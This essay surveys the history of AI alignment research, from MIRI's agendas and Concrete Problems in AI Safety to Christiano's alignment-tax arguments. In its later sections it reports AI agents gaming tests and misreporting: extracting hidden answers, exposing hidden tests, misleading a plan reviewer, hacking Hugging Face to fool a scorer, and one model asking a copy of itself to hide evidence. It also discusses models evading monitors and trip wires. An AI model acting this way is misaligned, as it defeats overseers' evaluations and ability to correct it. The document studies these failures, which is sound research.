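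In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a longer critique. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a grant the year before despite strong reservations about its research. Dewey concentrated on highly reliable agent design, which covers the first four topics in the agenda. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if they did little other alignment research. Allowing for the alternatives, he put the chance at around 10%.

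His main doubt was whether the theory would ever apply to real systems. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design an AI system. The nearest example, AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, had had little practical use. The theory might be too different from systems like the neural networks of 2017 to explain them, or it might take too many resources to apply.

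Dewey also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential compared with other safety research. Dewey doubted that MIRI's unusual style fully explained the lack of support, since researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had taken up corrigibility and the specification of values. But he admitted that this evidence was imperfect, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy.

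He thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an approach he took largely from Paul Christiano. If this left important problems unsolved, he thought some would probably show up as failures in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers could respond. He made an exception for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied that he didn't expect every small flaw to cause a catastrophe. If a safety-conscious team asked how its project would fail, he would answer that the AI would most likely either not work or be so plainly misaligned that the team would know not to use it but couldn't fix it in time. He was more worried about early choices that look minor but are hard to undo. For example, the designers of the C programming language chose in the early 1970s to mark the end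 of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and that decision was still causing security flaws decades later.

Dewey asked which failures the theory would prevent. Soares answered that a research problem usually had no simple link to a particular failure, because a better understanding of reasoning should help with many failures at once. That is often true of basic science, but it makes the programme hard to evaluate, since no single failure or success can show whether the theory was needed.

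Their disagreement also depended on how much warning people would get. Dewey's approach needs informative failures and enough time to learn from them. The single fast takeoff that Yudkowsky feared might provide neither, so the theory might have to be ready in advance. In 2011, Yudkowsky had said that the "someone" who would build the AI was MIRI, but in his reply Soares imagined advice to another team.

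The large neural networks built since then have made the early reader look right about how to make AI capable. But Soares and Fallenstein had warned that people might build very capable systems without the theory, so these networks don't refute them. They also claimed that such systems were unlikely to be aligned if they became superintelligent, which nobody has been able to test.

### From machine learning to a single pivotal act

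MIRI moved closer to ordinary AI research in 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to align systems that learn from data, assuming they resemble existing ones but are far more capable, and listed eight research areas.

| Area | What researchers would try to achieve |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A system notices when its training leaves the right answer open, and asks |
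| Robust human imitation | It does what a trusted person would do, even in difficult tasks |
| Informed oversight | It acts in ways that an overseer can assess accurately |
| Generalizable environmental goals | It changes the world as intended, without just fooling its sensors |
| Conservative concepts | It learns concepts that exclude very unusual cases |
| Impact measures | It reaches its goal with few side effects |
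| Mild optimization | It stops when it has done the job well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | It has no built-in reason to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources |

In an old story that illustrates the first area, an army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the photographs were in sunshine and all the American ones were under cloud, so the network learned to detect brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect that its training photographs included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days. One existing method keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions it makes no critical mistakes, but one of the hypotheses had to be correct, and efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses.

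Informed oversight is difficult because some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect. A program that writes novels could copy an obscure book and disguise what it had done, and a human judge smarter than the program might still miss it. Christiano had suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the books it had drawn on. Nobody knew how to design a report that would also expose kinds of cheating the designers had not anticipated.

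These problems still concern one system and its overseers, but Taylor and colleagues expected more people to work on them. They noted that the machine learning community was already interested in many of the eight areas, and they thought alignment would need both applied and theoretical researchers. But they kept MIRI's unusually high standard of safety. They wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they rejected any long-term solution that relied on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy.

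Mild optimization and impact measures suit an AI with a limited task. Soares likewise recommended that developers start with goals of limited scope and not try to solve all of morality first. MIRI later planned for a minimal aligned AI, capable enough to perform one "pivotal act" and little more. This was Yudkowsky's term for an action that greatly improves humanity's prospects, such as preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. The system would need to know much less about human values than one carrying out coherent extrapolated volition, but it would still need enough power to affect every other developer.

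The plan combines the two pictures of how AI arrives. It assumes that several groups may be able to build dangerous AI, since otherwise nobody would need to stop them. It also assumes that one careful group gets far enough ahead to act before the others launch their own systems. A smaller task makes alignment easier but does not create that lead.

MIRI eventually ended most of its alignment research. In 2020, it reported that the confidential programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In its 2024 strategy update, it gave the broader reason that the field as a whole was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. These reasons do not settle whether the problems it chose in 2014 were the right ones.

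### Can people delegate alignment research to AI?

AI systems now do some alignment research, so the agenda's test of delegation applies to real cases. Soares and Fallenstein gave two reasons for caution. First, an AI with incentives to deceive its programmers might sabotage the work, and they thought it unsafe to delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent system with such incentives. Second, people might not understand a task well enough to specify it. Before probability theory was developed, for example, it would have been very hard to explain to a machine what counted as a good way to revise its confidence in a claim.

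In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated researchers on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and giving in to requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

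Three to five benchmarks measured progress on each fault. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8 and a perfect score is 1, it has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so they could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another. The evaluation rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents could not use test data or train the model to imitate a stronger one, and a hidden benchmark tested whether the improvement carried over.

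For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations. For deception, Anthropic reported that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

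Those figures make the comparison with humans look more even than it was. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, but they could not test and improve it. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat this as a direct contest. They concluded that agents could supply many promising methods for people to refine.

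They also tried having a weaker system align a stronger one, the arrangement that matters most for successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65% on a Petri test covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This took only about 2,400 examples, although the early version had already received some alignment training.

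These results count against any broad claim that people cannot delegate alignment research. They also show that one company's safety methods can work on another's models, since Anthropic's system improved models made by Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. But the study did not involve either of the difficulties that Soares and Fallenstein had raised. People had already defined the faults and chosen the measures of success, and the agents were not making a determined effort to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues first called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that are already well understood.

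The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent retested an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan, for instance by disguising forbidden training data. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the figure covers only the cheating that the monitor found, and both the reviewer and the final check used Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. A system that tried harder to hide its cheating might avoid detection much more often, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that such a system could manipulate the evaluations.

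An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, came closer to the agenda's concern with successors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers at this task, which was also well specified.

Much alignment research has no such measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if it had no hidden aims. People have to judge whether good test results imply good behaviour in situations too dangerous to test, and they may make consistent mistakes. Training an AI to win their approval then favours the mistakes they are least likely to notice. Agents built from the same model may also share an error, so many agreeing studies can be weaker evidence than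 they seem.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. The plan raises the problem of Vingean reflection again, but relies on experimental evidence instead of proof. If one assessment is wrong, people may use a misaligned system to help assess its successor.

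## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and its address to machine learning researchers

MIRI's 2014 agenda left most of the work on safe AI to a few theorists. More than 8,000 people signed a 2015 open letter supporting a much broader effort. The letter was based on *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015. Stuart Russell is a co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford, later wrote the 2017 critique of MIRI's research.

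### Work for economists, lawyers and computer scientists

Russell and colleagues began with problems that AI was already causing or soon would. They wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take over and how wages would change. Lawyers would have to work out who is liable when a self-driving car causes harm. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers could still face 20,000 lawsuits.

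Computer scientists had four topics, each with a near-term and a long-term version.

| Topic | Question | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that a car's software meets its specification | Do the same for a system that keeps modifying itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Make sure the specification describes what people want | Teach a system values that nobody can write out in full |
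| Security | Can I keep attackers out? | Detect intrusions and malicious software | Contain a system that may itself be dangerous |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Hand control from the car to the driver | Shut down a system that has reasons to resist |

A proof that a system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the system's behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Suppose ψ requires a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can meet this requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

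Russell and colleagues raised the intelligence explosion at the very end of their discussion of long-term control and did not argue that one was likely. They quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism" about the idea but still wanted more research on it. They compared long-term safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. MIRI's problems are a few entries in the paper's long list, with the Löbian obstacle under verification and corrigibility under control.

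Russell and colleagues did not consider how many projects might reach very capable AI, but the Future of Life Institute's companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, does. Its contributors thought several projects were more likely to take off together if the takeoff was slow, if they shared most of the necessary ideas and tools, and if nobody needed special resources such as specialized hardware. They mentioned two opposing views of whether several projects would be safer than one. Competitors might cause more accidents, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, or a balance of power might let them cooperate and monitor each other. The contributors did not choose between these views, but asked which situations with several projects would collapse into one with a single leader.

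Their advice on containing a dangerous AI fits a world with many developers. They wanted containment software to be fast, flexible and familiar enough that AI builders would choose it, and they proposed judging it by whether leading researchers adopted it. Such adoption matters most if many teams can decide whether to take the precaution.

The broader plan also had more scope for work on conflicts between the people an AI affects. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later research agenda, MIRI's 2014 topics did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders, but the law and ethics section of the 2015 paper can be read as addressing them.

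### Five ways to cause an accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) focuses on a narrower subject, accidents in machine learning systems. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about how the system learns, or make other errors in building it.

This definition excludes deliberate harm, which covers security problems, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system, and abuse, such as a criminal training an AI to break into websites. Amodei and colleagues supported research on both, and on privacy, fairness and economic policy, but left all five subjects out of their list.

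They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits things that matter | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| The robot can satisfy the objective in an unintended way | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
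| Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The robot learns by trying dangerous things | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The robot's surroundings differ from those it trained in | Robustness to distributional shift | Use office cleaning habits in a factory, where they are dangerous |

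Each problem came with experiments that researchers could start at once. To study oversight, they could train a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, reveal the score for only a random 10% of attempts, and test whether the program learned nearly as fast as one that always received its score. To study distributional shift, they could train a speech recognizer on standard recordings and test whether its confidence matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

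Amodei and colleagues thought public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligence with the wrong objective. They thought useful discussion was possible without these scenarios and that invoking them could make it speculative and imprecise, though they did not claim the scenarios were impossible. They expected their five problems to grow as AI systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complex surroundings and acted with less supervision. A speech recognizer that only suggests text can do little harm, but a system that runs an industrial process can do damage before people can correct it.

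### Moving a box without breaking the vase

Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they could not list everything else the robot might damage, such as walls or electrical sockets. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment.

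The simplest version penalizes the distance between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. The robot would then try to maximize

task reward − λ·*d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀)

where *d* measures how much two states differ and λ is the penalty for each unit of difference.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem with this. Moving the box earns 10 points, *d* counts the objects that someone has moved or broken, and λ is 3. While the robot works, a colleague rearranges five chairs for a meeting.

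| What the robot does | Score, compared with the starting state | Score, compared with a passive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the box and leaves the chairs alone | −8 | 7 |
| Moves the box and puts the chairs back | 7 | −8 |
| Moves the box, breaks the vase and leaves the chairs alone | −11 | 4 |
| Does nothing | −15 | 0 |

Under the first penalty, the robot scores best by undoing its colleague's work, and it would have the same reason to keep the colleague out of the room. Such a robot resists every change, including natural ones and those that other people or machines make.

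*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests comparing the result of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had been passive, for example by standing still. The last column of the table uses this comparison. The colleague moves the chairs in either case, so the robot loses no points for them and has no reason to interfere. It still loses points for breaking the vase, so it will go round the vase if the detour lowers its score by less than 3 points.

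Passive behaviour is hard to define, however. A robot that stops moving while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. Amodei and colleagues proposed that designers could instead use a policy they know to be safe but inefficient, and let the robot improve on it. The result also depends on how designers describe the room. A spinning fan never changes if the description records only that it is on, but changes constantly if the description includes the position of its blades. The comparison can also penalize helpful acts, because catching a vase that would otherwise have fallen counts as a change.

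Another idea was to penalize a robot for putting itself in a position to do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, the amount of information an agent's choices can transmit to its future surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million houses provides only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent has far more empowerment if someone is writing down everything it does, even if nobody ever reads the notes.

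Designers might also train the penalty separately from the task. Painting robots and cleaning robots have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a penalty one robot has learned might work for the other. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a simulated room in which the goal stays the same but the obstacles change every time. If a robot learned to avoid obstacles nobody had told it about, researchers could try more realistic surroundings.

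### The same question for a superintelligence

MIRI's 2014 agenda included a version of this problem called "domesticity". Soares and Fallenstein asked how to give an intelligent agent a safe incentive to have little impact on the world. They noted that an agent cannot avoid affecting the physical world, because its memory is physical. Telling it to use only its own hardware would not stop it from turning its motherboard into a radio. Its behaviour also influences its programmers, who then affect the world in unpredictable ways.

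Both papers cite work from 2012 by Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher whose idea MIRI used for the shutdown problem. They ask the same question, but it is much harder to answer for a superintelligence. If MIRI's agent only answered its programmers' questions, each answer would still change what they did next, and the effects would spread until much of the world differed from what it would have been. A penalty on all these differences could outweigh the value of any answer, while a penalty on only some would leave the agent free to do harm through the rest.

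The designers of an office robot can limit the comparison to one room and a few hours. If they forget to account for a vase, the robot may break it, but the loss is small and they can correct the penalty. Amodei and colleagues hoped to limit incidental harm in this way and still expected designers to test their systems thoroughly. Soares and Fallenstein were thinking of a system that might resist correction after its first serious mistake. MIRI's 2016 agenda on machine learning also covered impact measures, so the two lines of research were moving closer together.

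Both papers mention the evolved circuit that worked by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein saw it as a reason to develop a theory before building anything powerful, whereas Amodei and colleagues treated it as one of many cases of reward hacking, a problem they thought researchers had studied too theoretically and should now reproduce in experiments.

### A problem for the whole research community

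Amodei and colleagues wrote that the problems they described were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day, and that they wanted the AI and machine learning communities to anticipate such problems. They did not predict how many laboratories would develop advanced AI, and readers have to infer their other assumptions from the examples and methods they chose.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses online advertising, speech recognition, robot helicopters and power grids. Many organizations might develop AI for these ordinary uses, so the paper seems to assume that AI will be widely used. It also seems to assume that people will usually survive a failure and learn from it. Amodei and colleagues note that designers can often correct reward hacking in simple systems without much harm, but warn that this might become more difficult. Their proposals for shared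 test environments assume that many research groups will work on the same problems.

All of this fits distributed progress better than a local takeoff, but it does not rule out a local takeoff, because a leading project could use published safety research as easily as anyone else. The paper also leaves out competition. None of its examples involves a developer who knows a safer method but avoids it because a rival is close behind. Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, wrote about that problem separately.

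### Failures of management

Even without a race, a developer may fail to use the precautions it has. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested three of the five problems against real cases, all from before 2020. They traced the causes largely to organizations and to how people used the systems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses self-driving cars as its example for safe exploration. Companies were testing and improving these cars on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was not using a crossing, and its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review recordings of their operators but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

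In May 2016, a Tesla in Florida drove into a truck because its software could not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over but relied too much on the automation, and the board found that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention did not work well. Both cars had a person who could intervene, but neither company had made sure the person was ready.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was a contest for which Netflix released viewing records to improve its recommendations. Customers sued because the records could expose private information. Raji and Dobbe argued that calling such side effects unintended hides a conflict of interest, because a company may knowingly accept harm to people with less power. They also discussed harms that occur before a model makes any decision, such as the exploitation of poorly paid workers who label its training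 data.

The example for scalable oversight was an IBM Watson system meant to advise cancer doctors. A hospital in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept its developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and published studies. Regulators approved an important new drug after tests on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors then revised their lung cancer guidelines, but Watson did not change its recommendations on the basis of four cases. The project ended before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on a patient.

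Raji and Dobbe concluded that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. Their four cases, picked to match the categories, are too few to establish this. They also did not examine distributional shift, which describes the Tesla crash well. Amodei and colleagues had warned that a safety check such as "does my visual system believe this route is clear?" can fail silently when a scene differs too much from the training data. A car that detected its own uncertainty might have slowed down.

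But a warning helps only if someone is ready to act on it, and Uber's managers neglected a safeguard they already had. The cases therefore show that technical solutions are not enough, though technical problems may still be common. The Netflix case is partly a dispute about scope, since Amodei and colleagues treated privacy as a separate subject.

Raji and Dobbe wanted the people affected by AI to help set its safety requirements, so that a small group of developers would not decide alone. Their proposal returns to some of the legal and economic work in the 2015 paper, and it resembles Hanson's view that insurers, regulators and courts should share responsibility with developers.

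### Would later failures resemble the early ones?

Another objection is that the failures of weak systems may teach researchers little about strong ones. The Future of Life Institute's survey describes an argument that the control problem changes fundamentally when AI passes the human level. If so, good experimental results on weaker systems are not enough. Researchers would need a convincing argument that a solution will still work on stronger systems before it made sense to test it.

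Soares and Fallenstein gave a reason to expect such a change with reward hacking. They thought that punishing a very capable agent for trying to take control of its own reward would only give it an incentive to hide its aims until it was too powerful to stop.

Amodei and colleagues expected the basic problems to remain and become more important as AI improved, so they believed that experiments on existing systems would help with a wide range of near and distant risks. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning.

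*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* accepted part of the objection, though. One of its proposals was trip wires, weaknesses that designers leave in a system on purpose to see whether the AI exploits them. The paper acknowledged that a sufficiently capable AI might recognize a trip wire, avoid it and do harm elsewhere that is harder to notice. Experiments are therefore a good guide to faults that an AI does not hide, but they may be misleading about an AI that knows what its testers are looking for.

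### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking is a useful test of this disagreement because researchers now have evidence from much more capable systems. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues explained that designers can often measure only part of what they want. An office robot normally uses more bleach when it does more cleaning, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues also expected more complex systems to have more bugs to exploit, and AI agents were already using glitches to win video games.

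*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested several partial remedies. Designers could limit the maximum reward, combine several measures, or train a second system to look for behaviour that scores well but that people dislike. The paper acknowledged that each had gaps. For example, a limit on reward would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, and one trick might fool several measures at once.

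In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defined cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that OpenAI's documentation also acknowledged cases of cheating.

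The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's ability. METR tries to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks. The estimate depended mainly on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

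| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures reliable and cautioned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The results don't show how Sol came to behave this way, because METR tested a finished model and did not study its training.

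In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered a more serious incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to trick a test's scorer.

Amodei and colleagues identified reward hacking in simple systems, and ten years later it was a practical problem in some of the most capable models, which supports their argument. The objection that stronger systems might hide their faults also looks more serious. In one incident that OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

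METR still found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had noticed the problem and reported it. OpenAI had also avoided training the model on its written reasoning, since doing so might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the rate of cheating would therefore be ambiguous unless researchers could find out why it happened.

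Outside researchers are poorly placed to do this. In 2016, a university group could run the pole-balancing experiment by itself. By contrast, METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, although METR said the review did not change its conclusions. METR could not determine from an ordinary pre-release test whether training was just making models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and said that doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

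## Christiano's case for alignment that competing developers can afford

Developers may avoid a safer method if using it would put them behind their rivals. Paul Christiano built his research around this problem, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* leaves out. He expected many developers to approach powerful AI at about the same time, so an alignment method would do little good unless nearly all of them could use it without falling behind.

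### Aligning the kind of AI that people already know how to build

In a November 2016 essay, Christiano considered "prosaic" AI, his term for AI that can replicate human behaviour but is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by giving existing learning methods more data and computing power. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. He noted that over the previous thirty years such methods had done surprisingly well against approaches that require programmers to understand how thinking works.

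Christiano thought a 10% chance was enough to organize a research field around, partly because prosaic AI was the kind most likely to arrive soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment research would be perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it took longer. He also expected other kinds of AI to use many of the same techniques.

Christiano argued that knowing the design of advanced AI would save alignment researchers only a limited amount of work. He was replying to people who thought the research should wait until the design was known. If the most likely design has a one in four chance of being the right one, researchers who assume it will waste their time in three cases out of four, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most four times as efficient.

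Christiano's main example of the danger was an organization that an AI runs for profit. The AI might sell cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate people, extort money and influence government policy. The organization's shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and the law could restrain it. In time, many such organizations could become more powerful than their owners or the police. Developers knew how to train a system to raise a number such as profit, but they had no ready method for training it to do what the shareholders really wanted.

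If everyone agreed to use only systems weak enough to control, any developer could gain by breaking the agreement, and a few who did might quickly overtake the majority who kept it. Christiano thought people would probably cope, though with a significant risk of disaster. He listed fragmented AI development among the things that would increase that risk. In the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, only the winner's precautions mattered.

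Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be confident that a problem is insoluble, because this is a claim about every possible solution. If alignment did turn out to be insoluble for prosaic AI, he wanted to know early. Developers would then have good reason to coordinate, since they could not hope to catch up on alignment after building the AI.

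Christiano's goal was also less demanding than MIRI's. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI thought success meant guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them. MIRI's goal requires some control over every future developer, but Christiano's allows each generation to pass unsolved problems on to a more capable one.

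### Why a leader would start from a world full of capable AI

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build it first. On this view, before anyone has incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have slightly less intelligent AI, which would already transform the economy and give its owner almost as much military power as the more intelligent AI would. Hanson had argued in 2008 that improvements would spread through trade and copying, while Christiano put more weight on the incentive to build early.

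If a company could raise $10 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and would have had six months of enormous profits. The same argument applies to military power. If the $10 billion system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier on a smaller advantage and used it to take the leader's property. The leader therefore faces competitors, armies and governments that already use systems nearly as good as its own.

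Christiano turned this into a prediction about economic growth. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and to double in eight years before it doubled in two. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the later debate, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years.

| Time for world output to double | Growth each year |
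|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

He called this a slow takeoff because of the intermediate stages, although growth of 19% a year would be far faster than anything the world economy has experienced. According to the same blog post, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees looks like a counterexample to this argument. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design tools, so a small change could greatly increase that ability. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, and if a simple change would make a product ten times better, they have a strong incentive to find it early. The blog post compares evolution to a company that spends years improving its products before anyone thinks of hiring a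 sales department. This is a good answer if companies can tell which lines of research will lead to powerful AI.

### The price of a safe method

A project with a lead of several years could align its AI by a slow and expensive method, but a developer whose rivals are weeks behind could not. In February 2017, Christiano wrote that researchers should therefore look for "competitive" methods, which would make an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any method. He pointed out that a developer can easily avoid building unsafe AI, for example by building a spreadsheet instead, so the important question is how much the developer has to give up.

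If safety requires large sacrifices, the most capable systems will tend to belong to whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. A government could require all its developers to make those sacrifices, but its industry might then fall behind that of a less careful country. Christiano expected society to be willing to make some sacrifices for safety. He wanted researchers to keep them small because larger ones would make agreement harder to reach.

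He also wanted methods to be secure, working even in the worst circumstances, and scalable, continuing to work as learning systems became more powerful. He knew these requirements were very demanding. He insisted on them partly because people can easily persuade themselves that a somewhat costly or fragile method will be good enough. But researchers might spend years failing to meet his standard without proving it impossible, even though a less perfect method would have been safe enough in practice.

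The extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a system safely is called the alignment tax. A simple calculation converts a cost in computing power into a delay. Effective compute is the computing power available to a developer, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose that it doubles every *d* months for every developer, and that a safe method needs a fraction *t* more of it than an unsafe method does to reach the same capability. A careful developer has to wait until its effective compute has grown by a factor of 1 + *t*. In *x* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*x*/*d*), so the delay is given by

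2^(*x*/*d*) = 1 + *t*, or *x* = *d*·log₂(1 + *t*)

| Extra compute for the safe method | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 900% | 20 months | 10 months |

The same formula gives the largest tax a leader can take on without falling behind. If compute doubles every six months, a developer with a three-month lead can use 41% more compute for safety and still finish level with its nearest rival. With a one-month lead, it can use only 12% more.

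Faster progress shortens the delays in the table, but it also means that any fixed delay puts a developer further behind. Suppose a careful developer has people test each system for three months before release. If compute doubles every six months, a rival that skips the tests can train its next system with 1.4 times as much compute. If compute doubles every month, the rival can use eight times as much. A method that needs almost no extra computing power can therefore still make a developer uncompetitive if it depends on slow human work.

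The calculation assumes that a careful developer's resources keep growing as fast as everyone else's. A company that releases its products late may earn less, buy fewer computers and fall further behind. But customers want systems that do what they ask, so some alignment work pays for itself. Christiano's ideal was a tax whose share of a developer's total resources shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more powerful.

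### Iterated amplification

Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to meet these requirements. It is meant for work that people cannot judge well, so it could address the problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls scalable oversight. For example, developers could train a system to produce city plans that sound good to people, but to train one that plans cities better than people can judge, they might have to spend billions of dollars building its designs to see which worked.

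Iterated amplification tries to produce better judgements from the people and systems already available:

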